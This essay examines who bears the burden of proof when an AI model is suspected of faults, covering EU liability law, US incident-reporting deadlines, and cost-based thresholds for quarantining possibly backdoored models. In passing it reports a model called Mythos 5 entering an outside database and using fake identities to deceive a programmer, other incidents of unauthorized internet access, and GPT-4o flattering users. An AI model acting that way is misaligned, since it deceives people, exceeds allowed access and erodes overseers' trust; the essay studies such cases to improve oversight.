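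The Directive would not help the engineers' own company or the company whose database Mythos 5 entered. It covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data suffered by natural persons, and it excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A company that imports a foreign model into the EU can, however, be liable alongside the manufacturer. If a company substantially modifies a model outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market, the law treats that company as a manufacturer. It is less clear whether a data supplier can be liable, because the Directive doesn't say whether training data count as a component.

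National governments have to write these rules into their own law by December 9. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other states had drafts. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4. In countries that miss the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

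The burden may also vary between countries. Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, so a claimant there might only need to show that proof was difficult. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defense lawyers, question whether the Directive allows this. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defense that a defect was undiscoverable.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Security tests that summer had made liability a more pressing question. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over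 who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before it is on the market.

### What starts the reporting clock?

A duty to report an incident is a burden of production that applies before anyone makes an accusation. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*.

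New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but when the clock starts may matter more. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, it started when the developer learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, her office said the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer with strong but incomplete evidence would have to report under the "reasonable belief" wording, but under the wording from Hochul's office, it might investigate for months before the clock started.

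An unexplained rise in insecure code from 10% to 14% would not trigger California's reporting deadline under any reading of the law. The law covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even Mythos 5's fake identities probably wouldn't count, because the model used them to deceive a programmer outside Anthropic.

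The part about deception is awkward for investigators because it requires the developer to recognize deception, which it may be unable to establish. A developer that sees only a pattern can honestly say it has not discovered deception, and a developer that looks less closely will discover less. The American rule for banks avoids some of this problem by covering a bank that "has reason to suspect" a crime, whether or not the bank noticed it.

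A separate duty could require developers to report unexplained patterns in a short confidential notice that makes no claim about the cause. They would need to filter out false alarms first, because testing 1,000 harmless contexts at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50. Repeating those 50 tests on new tasks would leave two or three. The notice could give the size of the gap, the number of comparisons and the result of the repeat, which a developer can supply without knowing what went wrong.

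### Precaution and its costs

People who want to act before the cause is known often appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. It states that when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures. A group of scientists and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

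The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because restrictions create risks too. Strict drug approval protects patients from dangerous drugs but also denies them useful ones. A principle that forbade every risky step would forbid both approving a drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks, especially vivid ones, and ignore others.

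Suppose the company withdraws the coding model because 14% of its programs for one region are insecure, and returns to an older model whose programs are insecure 16% of the time. The precaution would leave customers with more security holes. The company might still prefer the older model if it feared that the newer one had a much more dangerous trigger, but it would have to compare the two risks to know which model was safer.

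Sunstein's objection is strong against a rule that counts only the risk of acting. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which already includes a test of cost-effectiveness, and Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe. His objection also doesn't establish who should supply the evidence for the comparison. A developer that says withdrawing its model would harm patients or small businesses is in a good position to know who uses it and for what, so it should have to produce evidence of that harm too.

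### Prove safety, or prove fault?

The best argument for making developers prove safety is that they would otherwise benefit from a lack of evidence. If a model stayed in use until an outsider proved a fault, the developer would gain from keeping poor records, refusing access and running few tests. If missing evidence counted against the developer instead, the developer would have a reason to produce it. The people at risk also can't inspect the model, and may never have chosen to use it. As in a safety case, the developer would need to show only that the model is safe enough for a stated use, not that it has no backdoor.

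The best argument for making accusers prove fault is that suspicion is easy to raise and may be impossible to disprove. If every supplier flagged by the first imaginary scanner had to prove its innocence or lose its business, the rule would punish more than ten innocent suppliers for each supplier of a backdoored model, and some suppliers of backdoored models might not have known about the backdoor. Competitors could also pay for repeated scans, at little cost, until one looked suspicious, and the accused supplier would have to respond every time.

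These arguments mostly concern different claims, so a regulator can accept both. It can ask a developer for evidence of safety before release and ask anyone alleging sabotage for evidence of it. If a developer can't explain a pattern, it may have to limit the model's use, but nobody should treat the lack of an explanation as an admission of sabotage.

A large company can pay for thousands of tests and outside reviewers before releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but a university or a small developer may not be able to. If every developer had to meet the same burden of proof before release, a few large companies might soon be the only ones releasing models. Outsiders would also lose access to model weights, which most of the backdoor detectors described earlier need. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial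 activity, though a company that gives away a model as part of its business may not qualify.

The developer of a hosted model can correct a mistake after release by withdrawing or repairing the model for everyone. Nobody can do this for open weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the evidence gathered before their release matters more.

One reasonable way to divide the burden would be for the original developer to publish its test results and what it knows about the training data, and for anyone who builds the model into a service to show that it is safe for that use. A hospital and a hobbyist using the same weights would then face very different burdens. This would not work for people who download a model to attack others, since they will never submit a safety case. If a model could give them serious help, its developer is the only party a regulator can ask for evidence before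 the weights are released.

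## How much evidence should each kind of action require?

How much evidence is enough depends on what somebody plans to do with it, while the burden of proof determines only who has to supply it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of doctors, who may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

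### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that the suspected cause is present. C1 is the cost of acting when it is absent, and C2 is the cost of failing to act when it is present. Acting is a mistake only if the cause is absent, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1. The expected cost of not acting is p × C2. Acting is therefore better when

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1,

which rearranges to

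p > C1/(C1 + C2).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with H in place of C1 and B in place of C2.

Suppose that quarantining a clean model costs a company 1 unit and leaving a backdoored model in use costs 50. The company should then quarantine any model whose chance of having a backdoor is above 1/51, or about 2%. A model flagged by the first imaginary scanner had an 8.7% chance, so the company should quarantine it. Quarantining all 1,094 flagged models would cost 999 units, 1 for each clean model. Leaving them all in use would cost 4,750 units, 50 for each of the 95 backdoored models.

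Suppose that publicly accusing an innocent supplier does 9 units of harm and failing to name a guilty one does 1. An accusation then requires at least a 90% probability that the supplier is guilty, and 8.7% is far below that. A second independent flag would raise the probability of a backdoor to just over 90%, but the accusation also claims that the supplier planted it. If other people had planted half of all such backdoors, the probability that this supplier did it would be only about 45%.

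The losses have to match the event that p describes. Suppose an attacker uses only one backdoor in ten, and each one used does 500 units of damage. Leaving a backdoored model in use then causes an average loss of 50, which should be combined with the 8.7% chance of a backdoor. Someone who estimates the chance of an actual attack, 0.87%, should combine it with the full 500. Combining 0.87% with 50 would count the rarity of attacks twice and lead to wrongly leaving the model in use.

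### Why doctors ask for more than the formula does

People often want much more certainty than this calculation requires. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of how probable tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. The calculated thresholds were mostly 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%.

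One explanation is that doctors consider it worse to kill a patient with an unnecessary treatment than to let one die of an untreated disease. In a Rwandan study, allowing for cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. A company could similarly treat harm from its own wrongful quarantines as five times as bad as harm it failed to prevent. Its threshold would then rise from 2% to 5/55, or 9.1%, and it would leave the flagged model in use.

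Such a preference can be rational, but a company that profits from keeping a model in use has another reason to prefer inaction. It should therefore write down the extra weight so that others can question it.

Urgency also affects how much evidence is needed. In a South African study, doctors decided whether to treat imaginary patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their decisions implied a treatment threshold of about 80% probability for a stable hospital patient but 3.4% for an unstable one. Similarly, a company can wait for better evidence about a model that drafts advertisements, but may have to act sooner if the model controls payments.

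### When is another test worth running?

A further test is useful only if its result could change the decision. If a test catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones, the probability before the test should lie between

f × C1 / [f × C1 + s × C2]

and

(1 − f) × C1 / [(1 − f) × C1 + (1 − s) × C2].

Acting is unjustified below the lower limit and justified above the upper one, whatever the test result.

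For the quarantine decision, the second imaginary scanner (s = 95%, f = 1%) gives limits of about 0.02% and 28%. The flagged model, at 8.7%, falls between them. If the two scanners' errors are independent, a clean result from the second would lower the probability to about 0.5%, and the company could put the model back into use.

With the second scan, the company would wrongly quarantine about 10 clean models and release about 5 backdoored ones, at a total cost of roughly 250 units instead of 999. That saves about 0.7 units per flagged model, so the company should pay at most that much for each scan. If the second scanner repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the saving would fall to about 0.24 units per flagged model, so the scan could still be worth running, but only at a much lower price.

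The company can quarantine the model for the few days that the scan takes, which is much less disruptive than withholding it indefinitely. But another scan may not help the company decide whether to accuse someone, because no scanner can show who planted a backdoor.

### From saving the logs to naming a culprit

The table lists six actions, roughly in order of the harm they do if the suspicion is wrong.

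| Action | Can the company undo it? | Claim it must support | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Yes, by deleting them later | Something may be wrong | One odd result that nobody can explain |
| Retest | There is little to undo | Something may be wrong | A gap that stands out, even if it is the worst of many comparisons |
| Restrict some uses | Yes, at little cost | Something is wrong in those uses | The gap persists on new tasks |
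| Quarantine | Yes, but users lose the model in the meantime | A dangerous cause is a real possibility | A flag from a test with a known false positive rate, or a persistent gap where a fault could do serious harm |
| Retrain or withdraw | Only partly, and at high cost | The model does more harm than its replacement would | Repeated trials of both on the same tasks |
| Name a culprit | Hardly at all | This actor did it knowingly | Evidence from outside the model, such as instructions or access records |

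Preserving records needs the least evidence because nobody can do it later. The fourth incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting old transcripts for METR, and might never have found it without them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes European guidance that warns companies against overwriting datasets, altering log files or replacing the components involved in an incident, because this can make later analysis unreliable. Retraining a model can destroy evidence in the same way, so a company should keep a copy of the old weights.

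The EU's rule for high-risk AI systems also requires providers to report without waiting for proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, even if it is still investigating.

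Restrictions are useful when the cause is unknown because they can limit the damage from several possible causes. For example, Anthropic reports that UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. Without that access, Mythos 5 can do less harm to outsiders, whether it was mistaken, reckless or dishonest.

A company doesn't have to take the six actions in order. If a fault could do serious damage within hours, the company should quarantine the model before retesting it.

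### The choice between two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic faced a difficult decision of this kind when it trained Mythos 5. It had early versions of a few alignment environments, such as the impossible tasks that reward a model for giving up. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these environments and one without.

The version without the environments did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the run-to-run variance that Anthropic had seen before, and the scores were generally comparable to those of Mythos Preview. Employees found this version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic chose this version and now considers removing the environments a mistake.

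If Anthropic acted on every difference as small as this one, it would also block many harmless improvements. Suppose a developer considers 100 changes to its training, of which 20 make the model worse. Test scores vary by chance, and each harmful change lowers the expected score by one standard deviation of that variation. The table compares three rules, with a penalty of 1 for each harmless change held back.

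| Hold back a change if the score falls by | Harmless changes held back (of 80) | Harmful changes accepted (of 20) | Total cost if accepting a harmful change costs 1 | Total cost if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.64 standard deviations (p < 0.05, one-sided) | 4 | 15 | 19 | 154 |
| More than half a standard deviation | 25 | 6 | 31 | 85 |
| Any amount | 40 | 3 | 43 | 70 |

The usual significance test minimizes the expected harm from mistakes if accepting a harmful change is as bad as blocking a harmless one. If accepting a harmful change is ten times as bad, holding back every change that lowers the score does less expected harm, even though it blocks half of the harmless changes. That rule would have kept the environments in Mythos 5.

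Run-to-run variance also matters less to this choice than it may seem. If the variation came from training, it gave good reason to doubt that removing the environments had caused the difference. But Anthropic was choosing between two finished models, and a model that is worse by chance is still worse. If the variation came from the tests, Anthropic could have reduced it by running more of them. In either case, more tests of the same two models would have helped, and Anthropic would not have needed to train new ones.

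The version without the environments also had updated rewards that penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees may have preferred it for that reason. If so, a third version with both the environments and the new rewards might have been just as usable and better behaved. This is more plausible now that Anthropic doubts the environments did much to cause laziness. Training a third version would have taken time and computing power, but it would have separated the effects of the two changes.

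Even with the evidence available then, a better rule would have been to test a model on whatever a safety measure was meant to teach before removing that measure. Here, that would have meant giving both versions impossible tasks and checking whether they stopped. Anthropic could have done this without foreseeing the attack on PyPI. It has since added a security exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

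This rule's false alarms would come mostly from one relevant test, rather than from every small drop in any score. The rule might still have missed the problem, because the early environments were few and of uncertain quality, and the later experiment that found a clear benefit used a broader set of environments.

OpenAI made a similar decision in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off". OpenAI released the update, and the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release and has since called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

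These two cases are not enough to show how often a slight warning is right. Companies publish explanations when a decision goes badly, and the public seldom hears about uneasy testers whose worries turned out to be unfounded. To estimate the false alarm rate, a developer would have to record every such warning before release and check later what happened.

### Should the investigator decide at all?

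To choose between the two versions, Anthropic had to judge whether a small regression was small enough to accept. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't avoid judgments like this. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

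Rudner's argument applies to statistics too. A researcher who uses a p-value threshold of 0.05 accepts some risk of a false alarm, whether or not they thought about who would be harmed by one.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, but argues that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch is safe might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis can suit both. Jeffrey thinks the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet judge how bad an error would be.

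Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he admits that this is a serious difficulty for his view, and that scientists don't normally work this way. Physics textbooks, for example, state laws without giving their probability.

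Jeffrey's advice suits someone who scans models for many customers. A label such as "backdoored" applies the same threshold to a bank and a hobbyist, who have very different things to lose. Customers may also disagree about the base rate, so the scanner's developer should report how often the result occurs in backdoored models and in clean ones. Each customer can then combine the ratio of those two rates, called the likelihood ratio, with its own estimate of the base rate and the harm each kind of mistake would cause it.

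Even so, the numbers still depend on value judgments. Someone has to decide how insecure a program must be to count as a failure, or whether preparing an attack counts as attacking. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found weaknesses in Rudner's argument, but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An investigator can't remove all such choices, but can list them and report how much the result changes under different ones.

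### What if nobody knows the costs?

No one can say exactly how much harm a backdoor would do, but the formula uses only the ratio of the two harms, and a rough estimate is often enough. At a probability of 8.7%, quarantine is the better choice whenever missing a backdoor is more than about 10.5 times as bad as quarantining a clean model. A company that thinks the ratio is between 20 and 500 can therefore choose quarantine without settling on an exact figure.

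Medical researchers use the same relationship in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers can vary the threshold to see where a test is useful. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a range of 5% to 30%, chosen in advance. A 5% threshold corresponds to treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary further examination, and a 30% threshold to treating it as about 2.3 times as bad.

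A range that wide would not settle the decision about the flagged model, because 8.7% lies inside it. The disagreement would then be about values, and the people at risk should have a say in it.

If missing a backdoor were a million times as bad as a wrongful quarantine, the threshold would be about one in a million, and the company would have to quarantine every model, including the replacement. C2 should therefore be the extra harm from keeping this model rather than using its replacement.

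The probability may be unknown as well. For such cases, Abraham Wald proposed choosing the rule whose worst case is least bad, which requires no base rate. Suppose the quarantine costs are 1 and 50. The second scanner misses 5% of backdoors, so following its verdict has an expected cost of 2.5 if the model has one. Quarantining every model never costs more than 1 per model, so under Wald's rule we would do that without running the scanner. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy, though he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise. It is usually better to work with a range of plausible base rates.

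### Ignored alarms and convenient assumptions

A low threshold produces many false alarms. At a probability of exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 quarantined models would be clean, and staff who kept finding nothing might stop looking carefully and soon learn to ignore a label like Tanveer's "suspicious".

The wasted attention is part of C1, and a company can reduce it by automating the first steps. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. No team could read that many, so Claude reviewed them, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Automated review makes a very low threshold practical, though the reviewing model may misjudge transcripts in the same way as the model that produced them.

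An interested party can get the answer it wants by choosing the base rate. If a developer assumes that 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, rather than 1 in 1,000, the probability that a flagged model has one falls from 8.7% to 0.9%, and the developer need not quarantine it. A rule that sets only the threshold is therefore easy to evade, so the rule must also specify the base rate, or at least who chooses it.

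A developer that sets its own threshold can reach a convenient answer even more simply, by ignoring damage to other people. It loses sales when it quarantines a model, while much of the damage from a backdoor falls on others. If the developer would bear only 5 of the 50 units of damage and ignored the rest, its threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%, and it would leave the flagged model in use. It could do this while reasoning correctly and sincerely believing its figures.

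Developers can also change the rules they must follow. *Claude Mythos The System Card* criticizes Anthropic for not making cyberattacks a major category in the third version of its scaling policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, even though the company already knew about Claude Mythos. The commentary offers only speculation about the reason, but outsiders can't easily rule out a self-serving one when the same company builds the model and writes the policy.

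### Fixing thresholds in advance

One remedy is to choose the threshold before seeing the results. This prevents a company from deciding that a regression is small because it already likes the model. The rule should specify the test, the number of attempts, the result that triggers action, the action, and who can make an exception. If Anthropic had decided in advance how much worse a version without the environments could be, the employees' preference could not have influenced that limit.

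Fixed thresholds can catch only problems that someone has thought to test for. OpenAI's pre-launch checks for GPT-4o didn't include a test for flattery, so the model could have passed every threshold based on them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over proxy measurements or testers' concerns, even when other results look good. This will cause some false alarms, but testers can notice problems that no one has measured.

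A company could allow for surprises by making exceptions to its rules easier to get for delaying a release than for permitting one. Any senior tester could delay a release for a short, fixed period while the company ran a test designed for the tester's concern. Releasing a model that had failed a threshold would require written reasons and the agreement of someone with no stake in the launch. Ending the delay automatically would limit the time lost to a false alarm and prevent a vague worry from blocking a model forever.

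A developer can fix a threshold in advance and still choose a lenient one. For harms that fall mostly on outsiders, a regulator could set the minimum value of C2 and leave the developer to estimate the cost of quarantining its own model. Developers should also publish their thresholds before testing and keep old versions available, so readers can see whether a threshold changed after a model failed to meet it.
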